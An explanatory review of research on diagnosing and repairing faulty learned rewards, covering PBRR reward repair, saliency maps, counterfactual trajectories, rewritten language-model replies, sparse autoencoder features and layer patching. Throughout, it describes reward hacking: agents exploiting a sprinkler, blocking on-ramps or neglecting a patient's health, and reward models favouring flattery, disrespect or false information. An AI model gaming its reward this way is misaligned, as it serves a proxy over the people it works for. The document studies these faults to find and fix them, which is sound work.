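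In one of their test tasks, an agent should water tomatoes on a grid. A sprinkler square makes all the tomatoes look watered, and the hand-written reward depends on how they look, so the agent goes to the sprinkler and stays there. Suppose this reward gives 10 to the sprinkler trajectory, 3 to a reference trajectory that waters a few tomatoes, and 9 to an untried route that waters all of them. The evaluator prefers the reference to the sprinkler. The model can fit this label by raising the reference's reward above 10, in which case the next policy copies the reference. It can also fit the label by lowering the sprinkler's reward below 3, which leaves the untried route with the highest reward, so the next policy tries that route.

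PBRR favours the second option by adding two penalties to the usual preference loss:

$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(W)^2 + g(B)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(W)^2$$

Here $W$ is the preferred trajectory in a pair, $B$ is the other one, and $g(W)$ is the total correction along $W$. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the hand-written reward ranked correctly, and the first penalty discourages any correction to them. $D^-$ contains the pairs it ranked wrongly. The second penalty discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory in these pairs, so the model incurs the least penalty if it fits the label by lowering the other trajectory's reward. The penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the model can eventually make other corrections.

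This approach assumes that the hand-written reward is mostly too generous. It can get stuck if the reward undervalues the best behaviour. If the full watering route had scored 1 instead of 9, the policy might settle on another route that beats the reference and never try the best one.

### What the guarantees cover

The paper proves two kinds of result. The first is that the total true return lost during learning grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This matches an earlier method up to constant factors. The result assumes that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features, and it applies to a version of PBRR that explores other pairs of policies when the usual pair isn't informative enough. That version is impractical for complex tasks. The main experiments leave out the extra exploration, so the guarantee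 doesn't cover them.

The second result is that, in the simpler version, a policy that stays the same from one round to the next is at least as good as the reference policy. A policy that is optimal for the repaired reward has no regret under that reward, so none of its trajectories can have more regret under it than any trajectory from the reference policy. The previous round compared all these pairs, and the repaired reward agrees with every label, so the policy's trajectories also have no more true regret than the reference's.

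This proof assumes that evaluators judge by regret and make no errors, that they compare every trajectory either policy might produce, and that the training algorithm finds the best policy. In the experiments, the labels were noisy and based on return, and the algorithm was not guaranteed to find the best policy. The result also guarantees little if the reference policy is poor.

### Lockdowns, insulin, traffic and tomatoes

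Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulations in which a plausible reward is known to produce bad behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | What the policy does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out their political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health | 1,521 |
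| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

After two reward updates, PBRR's policies had substantially higher true returns than every competing method's on all tasks except traffic, where PBRR tied with standard RLHF. In a follow-up with nine runs per method, PBRR's lead over every competitor was statistically significant in at least one round on each of the other three tasks. No competitor significantly outperformed it on any task once the comparisons had begun.

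The competitors' failures show how misidentification arises. In the tomato task, standard RLHF was trained on many pairs in which the better trajectory visited more tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, it had learned to reward entering a tomato square, although the true reward counts only the first visit, so the agent stayed on one tomato. Another method, like PBRR, learned a correction to the hand-written reward, but it compared only trajectories from its own policy. Those all headed for the sprinkler, so the method learned to value the few tomatoes along the way and never explored the rest of the grid. Giving that method PBRR's loss didn't make it as efficient as PBRR on most tasks, and PBRR with the ordinary loss was much less stable, so PBRR's loss and its choice of trajectories both contributed.

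PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with the realistic ones. The choice of hand-written reward mattered more. When that reward was too harsh instead of too generous, PBRR still outperformed the other methods, but it needed more comparisons in the tomato task. When the starting reward was a random neural network, PBRR never came close to the best performance on that task. Doubling the noise in the labels, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time, also reduced performance.

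The team then trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards. Training for longer than usual improved the lockdown policy but eventually made the insulin policy worse. The repaired insulin reward probably still had faults that the comparisons hadn't corrected.

### Why they compare whole trajectories

A program labelled all of these pairs by comparing true returns, and the researchers wanted the labels to resemble human judgement. For short segments, the findings of Knox and colleagues suggest that labels based on regret would do this better. But computing regret in the insulin or traffic simulations would require knowing the best action in every state, which takes too much computation. The program could use returns instead because it compared complete trajectories, for which return and regret can give the same ranking.

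The researchers suspect that missing information about individual steps caused some of the instability in their results. In the insulin task, they departed from the plan by cutting each 5,760-step trajectory into thirds to save memory. The program discounted rewards by 0.99 per step, so for a steady reward, the first 300 steps of each 1,920-step piece carry about 95% of its weight. Those labels are much closer to judgements of short segments than the argument requires.

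### What repair needs besides an explanation

A saliency map can show that a reward model rewards spinning, but not what the correct reward would be, because the network never learned it. Someone has to add that information. A person who understands the fault can remove joint speed from the inputs, or replace the signed distance to the mouth with an absolute one. With PBRR, nobody has to identify the fault, but evaluators have to see the bad behaviour and prefer something else.

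A simulator is almost essential for PBRR, because each round trains a policy to exploit the current reward. Nobody could test the early insulin policies on patients. PBRR also needs a starting reward that contains some useful information, a second policy that behaves differently, and many judgements. Two rounds in the lockdown task took 12,482 comparisons of complete 192-step histories. A panel of public-health experts could not make these comparisons instantly, as a program can.

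The repair is also hard to interpret. The correction $g$ is another neural network, and its penalties apply to the total correction for each trajectory, so a large positive correction at one step can cancel a large negative one at another. Hatgis-Kessell's team judged the repaired rewards by the policies they produced. In these simulations, the ideal correction at each step is the true reward minus the hand-written one, so researchers could also measure how closely $g$ matches it, after allowing for reward shaping.

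## Testing explanations of a finished reward model

Tien and colleagues used saliency maps to find the faults in their robots' rewards, but only after the robots had failed. A developer would rather find such a fault before training a policy on the reward. Anyone who can run the reward model can test it by changing its input and seeing how the score changes, even if the model isn't a tree or a sum of named concepts.

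In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believe they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to a learned reward. They argue that a reward may be easier to understand than the policy trained on it. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can know that the car is going to the airport without being able to predict the driver's next turn.

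### Saliency maps, blurring and hand-made scenes

Michaud and colleagues made gradient saliency maps for a simple gridworld and used occlusion for Atari games. They blurred one region of the image at a time and measured how much the reward changed, a method that suits objects covering many pixels. They also built scenes by hand, including some that could never occur in the game, and fed them to the reward model.

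The reward models were trained on the true reward for each step of an expert's play, so inconsistent human labels can't have caused their faults.

In their gridworld, an agent earns 1 when it reaches and covers a goal block and 0 otherwise. The goal is in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The reward model receives an image from before each move and another from after it. Applying the true rule requires both, because the first image shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent is on top of it. But the gradients were large almost only in the second image. The researchers guessed that the model had learned a shortcut. An agent that reaches the goal hides it, so the model could give 1 when no goal is visible in the second image and 0 when one is.

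They tested this guess with three hand-made scenes. With no goal anywhere, the reward was close to 1. With the agent on one of two goals, it was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals in view, it was strongly negative, although the guess predicted 0. The model therefore seems to subtract something for each visible goal.

A policy trained on this reward still did well, even in a new version of the task with goals in both corners. In that version, the learned reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so the agent had a reason to reach a goal. Michaud and colleagues describe a task in which the reward would fail completely. If touching some object removed every goal, the agent would go to that object and earn nothing under the true reward.

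In the Atari game Breakout, the occlusion maps mostly highlighted the ball, but in the submarine game Seaquest, they highlighted the score display. Seaquest updates the displayed score at the same step as the reward, so the model can predict the reward just by detecting a change in the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, so the digits don't help predict the reward.

When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's output became much noisier, as the maps had suggested. They then trained policies with and without the display, using reward models that had been trained with it. The table shows each policy's true return.

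| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

When the learned Seaquest reward lost its most salient input, the policy trained on it came closer to the policy trained on the true reward. The table gives no variation between runs, so the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the collapse that the saliency map might suggest.

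The maps can't predict this because they treat all changes in output alike. Multiplying every reward by 100 greatly changes the output but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the output only slightly, but it sends the agent to the wrong place. Michaud and colleagues suggest building methods around a measure such as EPIC, which ignores changes that don't affect the best policy.

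"Understanding Learned Reward Functions" recommends using saliency maps to form hypotheses, because a map quickly shows which inputs matter, and altered inputs to test them. In the paper's gridworld, the map showed only that the second image mattered. Hand-made scenes were needed to show that the model rewarded the absence of a goal.

### Saliency claims that failed their tests

Researchers often propose an explanation without testing it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about reinforcement-learning agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of these claims, which came from 11 papers, had further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 would be hard to test at all, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

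Atrey and colleagues formed three hypotheses from maps of Atari agents, then tested each one in versions of the games that let them move objects or change the score. The hypotheses were of the same kind as those 46 claims, but the claims themselves weren't retested. The agents' maps show what affects the choice of action, not the reward, but researchers make and read them in much the same way as maps of reward models.

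The first hypothesis was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the gaps that let the ball reach the top layers of bricks. The saliency map highlighted the area around a tunnel. When the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighted pattern didn't move with it, even when they moved the ball and paddle too. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence. The test doesn't show whether the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

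In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as prominent on saliency maps as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts, so the display did affect its play. But the score's saliency hardly changed, so the maps did not show which changes would hurt performance most.

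The last hypothesis was that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. The team got this impression from watching the maps, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation. Moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference either.

Atrey and colleagues also object that occlusion maps blur patches of the screen in a way the game cannot produce, so the network's response may reveal little about normal play. Moving an enemy produces a screen that could appear in the game. SCAR replaces words with blanks, which has a weakness similar to that of blurring.

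### What shares of a score cannot determine

There is also a mathematical reason why a division of the score can be a poor guide to how the model would score a different input. The feeding robot's learned reward, for example, was roughly the spoon's position $d$ (negative in front of the mouth) instead of $-|d|$.

Suppose we explain the reward at $d = -0.1$ by comparing it with the reward at a baseline of $d = -0.5$. Both the learned reward and the sensible one credit the position with an increase of 0.4. If the spoon then moves to $d = 0.1$, the learned reward rises by another 0.2, while the sensible one returns to its value at $d = -0.1$. The attribution at $d = -0.1$ is therefore the same whether the reward encourages feeding the person or pushing the spoon past their head.

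*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) proves that some methods that assign each feature a share of a model's output can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to a change in a feature. The result covers methods that, like Shapley values, are complete (the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline) and linear (adding two models adds their shares). The class of possible models must also be flexible enough that models with the same shares can behave very differently, a condition neural networks easily meet.

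The theorem shows that the shares alone provide no guarantee, but it doesn't show that attributions mislead for every trained model. The theorem matters less when the model's structure is simple. For example, if a return is the sum of independent step rewards, replacing one step changes the return by exactly the difference between the two steps' rewards. The theorem still applies to the network that computes each reward from its inputs.

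One can still test the model directly. Running the feeding reward at $d = 0.1$ immediately reveals the fault. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to learn about the model, then running it repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question.

### Replacing part of a trajectory

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a way to generate inputs for testing a reward model automatically, so that nobody has to choose them. The method takes part of an agent's trajectory, goes back to the state where that part began, and has the agent act differently from there. It then shows both versions with the average reward per step that the reward model gives each.

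In one illustration, a car that drives straight ahead gets a reward of 4 and one that swerves gets 2. The swerve also brings the car closer to the other lane, so this pair alone can't show whether swerving or being near the other lane lowered the reward. A pair in which the car drives straight but close to the other lane would help separate the two explanations.

The alternative comes from real actions in the simulator, so the agent could always have done it. This answers Atrey's objection to blurred images, but requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

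A trajectory has far too many alternatives to show them all. Wehner and colleagues choose among them by six criteria:

- Validity: the two versions get very different average rewards.
- Proximity: they are otherwise similar in the agent's positions and actions and in the surrounding objects.
- Diversity: the pair differs from earlier pairs in its length, its starting time and whether the alternative earns more or less than the original.
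- State importance: the pair starts at a point where the policy strongly favours some actions over others.
- Realism: the alternative earns a high reward compared with the original, so a policy trained on this reward might plausibly behave that way.
- Sparsity: both versions are short.

The method scales each criterion to between 0 and 1 and adds them with adjustable weights. The criteria often conflict. Long, dissimilar alternatives tend to produce bigger differences in reward, so improving validity often worsens proximity and sparsity.

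The researchers compared two ways of searching for good pairs. One adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. The other makes the agent deviate for three steps and then lets the policy continue. Tree search found better pairs, averaging 1.44 on the combined criteria, compared with 1.32 for the three-step method and 1.10 for random alternatives. It took about 15 seconds per pair instead of 5.

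### A network in place of a human reader

To test whether the pairs were informative, Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network on them as a stand-in for a person. The agent's task was to rescue people and use a fire extinguisher in a burning building, represented by a small grid. The reward model had learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations instead of preferences. The network received 46 hand-made features of each version, such as the average distance to the nearest person, and learned from 800 pairs to predict each version's average reward and the difference between the two averages.

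On new pairs, the correlation between the stand-in network's predictions and the reward model's output was at most 0.60. A correlation of 0.60 accounts for about 36% of the variation in reward, which is substantial but leaves most of it unexplained. Networks trained on pairs from tree search did best, and those trained on random pairs did much worse. The researchers suggest possible reasons for the limit, including too few examples, details lost in the 46 features, and a noisy reward model that often scored similar situations differently.

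Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the correlation unchanged, so a stand-in could correlate perfectly with the reward model and still wrongly encourage or discourage ending a task early.

These results are weak evidence of how well the explanations would work for people. A person won't study 800 pairs or calculate 46 features for each, and may notice something that isn't on the list. The criteria may also matter differently for people. Giving more weight to validity was most strongly associated with better predictions, while sparsity made little difference or hurt. A network can compare dozens of features at once, but people can keep track of only a few, so short examples may be essential for them. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the explanations help people, and they propose a user study. They also tested only one reward model in one environment.

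### Rewriting a reply to change the verdict

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) examine language reward models by changing the text they score. They start with a prompt and two replies, one of which the reward model scores higher. They then ask GPT-4o to make the higher-scoring reply worse, or the other one better, on one of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. GPT-4o first picks out the words relevant to the attribute, then focuses its changes on them.

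A rewritten reply is a counterfactual if it reverses the preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. In the paper's example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its score but leaves it ahead. Changing its advice from practising with a friend to copying from a friend reverses the preference.

The researchers tested the method on three fairly small reward models and three datasets, using 150 comparisons from each dataset. For each reply in a comparison, the method found a rewrite that reversed the preference in 69% of comparisons on harmlessness data, 80% on helpfulness data and 33% on a dataset with much longer replies. When GPT-4o rewrote replies at random, the figures were 22%, 21% and 4%. Some of the method's advantage comes from the design of the test, because the random rewrites didn't deliberately improve the losing reply.

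In one comparison about betting on dog fights, a reward model trained partly on harmlessness data correctly preferred a reply that avoided the question. But making that reply disrespectful to the user raised its score, and so did adding false information. The other reply also scored higher with added details about how to spot a winning dog, in one case higher than the reply that avoided the question. In further tests, two reward models with 8 billion parameters also favoured disrespectful rewrites.

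Rewrites can also reveal differences between reward models that prefer the same reply, which accuracy on the original pair can't show. In another comparison, two models both preferred a reply that refused to give out private information about a phone number. One model's preference reversed when GPT-4o made the refusal less assertive or less appropriate in tone. The other's didn't, but it did reverse when the rewrite made the reply less sensitive or less informative.

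A rewrite labelled "less harmless" may differ from the original in other ways, such as length or wording. Jiang and colleagues made their edits more local than random rewrites, but their rewritten replies in the harmlessness data still had an average word-level edit distance of 0.65 from the originals, against 0.81 for random rewrites. The change in score reflects the whole edit, so attributing it to a single attribute remains a hypothesis. Several different rewrites targeting the same attribute would be a better test than one.

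### Looking for features inside the model

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs (2024) looked for the causes of a score inside a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of one layer from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as an apology. The dictionaries covered six layers and had about 32,000 features each.

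Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so Riggs used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the score, then removed the top 300 one at a time to measure their real effects. Riggs then wrote new replies that should trigger the features that mattered.

One group of features responded to "No problem" after a "Thank you". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score without improving the answer. Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also raised the score. Web addresses lowered the score so much that a reply with an invented address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

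Removing the relevant features reduced these differences but usually didn't eliminate them, so other parts of the model also contributed. For some features, such as those that responded to famous people and films, no reply based on them changed the score as expected. Riggs examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, out of about 155,000.

A reader of the post counted web addresses in the training data. In 940 pairs only the rejected reply contained one, and in 199 only the preferred reply did. A rule against web addresses would get about 83% of these pairs right, so the model probably learned the rule from them. But the artificial test replies don't show whether the model applies the rule without exceptions to ordinary replies. It might have learned exceptions that cover many of the 199 pairs.

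Another reader asked whether the autoencoder was needed. Developers already read highly scored replies, notice a pattern such as length, and lengthen a reply to see if the score rises. Riggs replied that features can help isolate an effect, because someone who shortens a reply may also remove its final full stop without realising that the model rewards punctuation. This advantage is plausible, but Riggs didn't compare the two approaches.

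### Splitting the score by layer

An attribution can also divide the score among parts of the network instead of parts of the reply. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that does this for language reward models.

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the list. If $e$ is the starting list for the last token, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the two blocks in layer $\ell$ add, the final list is

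$$h = e + \sum_{\ell}(a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

The reward model multiplies each number in $h$ by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant $b$. Writing the weights as $w$, the score is

$$r = w \cdot h + b = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell}\big(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Each term is one block's contribution to the score. Just before the final step, the model rescales $h$ to a standard size. If we treat that scale as fixed, the terms add up exactly to the score, but altering any block changes the scale and so changes how much every other block counts.

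Even an exact split of the score among blocks doesn't show how the score would change if a block were removed. Suppose two blocks contribute 1 and 5 to a score of 6, and the second calculates 4 of its 5 from the first block's output. Removing the first block would lower the score by 5, although its contribution is only 1. Removing a block with a large contribution can also lower the score by less than that contribution, if a later block makes up for the loss.

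Patching directly tests how much a block's output affects the score. Nadaf ran the reward model on a preferred reply, replaced one block's output with the same block's output for the rejected reply, let the rest of the model continue, and measured how much the score changed.

The two methods disagreed badly. Nadaf tested two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 32 layers and 64 blocks. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of each block's contribution and the size of its patching effect. If the contributions predicted the patching effects well, the correlations would be close to 1.

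| Type of comparison | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the helpfulness comparison for Skywork, the largest contributions came from the feed-forward blocks in the last three layers, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The largest patching effects were all in the first two layers, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. Someone who read only the contributions would have looked for the source of the preference in the last layers instead of the first.

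Each correlation comes from a single pair of replies, because patching all 64 blocks takes about half an hour, while computing the contributions takes ten seconds. The split is also less exact for ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, whereas the library uses their plain average by default.

Patching may also give wrong answers. An effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected replies on helpfulness. Swapping the output of the first layer inserts information about one text while the model is processing another, which may create an internal state that no real reply could produce. The large early effects suggest that patches need checking, and the library includes a test for such states. Nadaf treats contributions as useful for exploration and patching as necessary for causal claims. Michaud and colleagues reached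 a similar conclusion about maps and altered inputs.

### Faults with a known answer

If researchers know a reward model's fault in advance, they can check whether an explanation reveals it. Jiang and colleagues could make a weaker version of this check because two of their reward models had the same architecture but different training data, and only one had trained on the harmlessness dataset. On that dataset, the preferences of the model trained on it were most likely to reverse when a rewrite affected attributes such as harmlessness, sensitivity or neutrality, as one would expect from its training. But the researchers knew about the difference in training data when they interpreted the results.

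Nadaf proposes a stricter test but hasn't run it. The researcher would leave one quality, such as factual accuracy, out of the evaluation used to build a reward model. The library would then calculate which quality the evaluation covers worst, and the researcher would train a policy on the reward to see whether that quality is the one that deteriorates. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, unlike an explanation of a fault that somebody has already found.

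This would test the software's prediction, not whether a person can use an explanation. To test whether a person can, the people looking for the fault would have to be different from those who planted it, and some of them should have only the scored replies. Otherwise, a success could mean that the fault was easy to spot. Some reward models should also have no planted fault, to show how often an explanation leads people to report a problem that isn't there.
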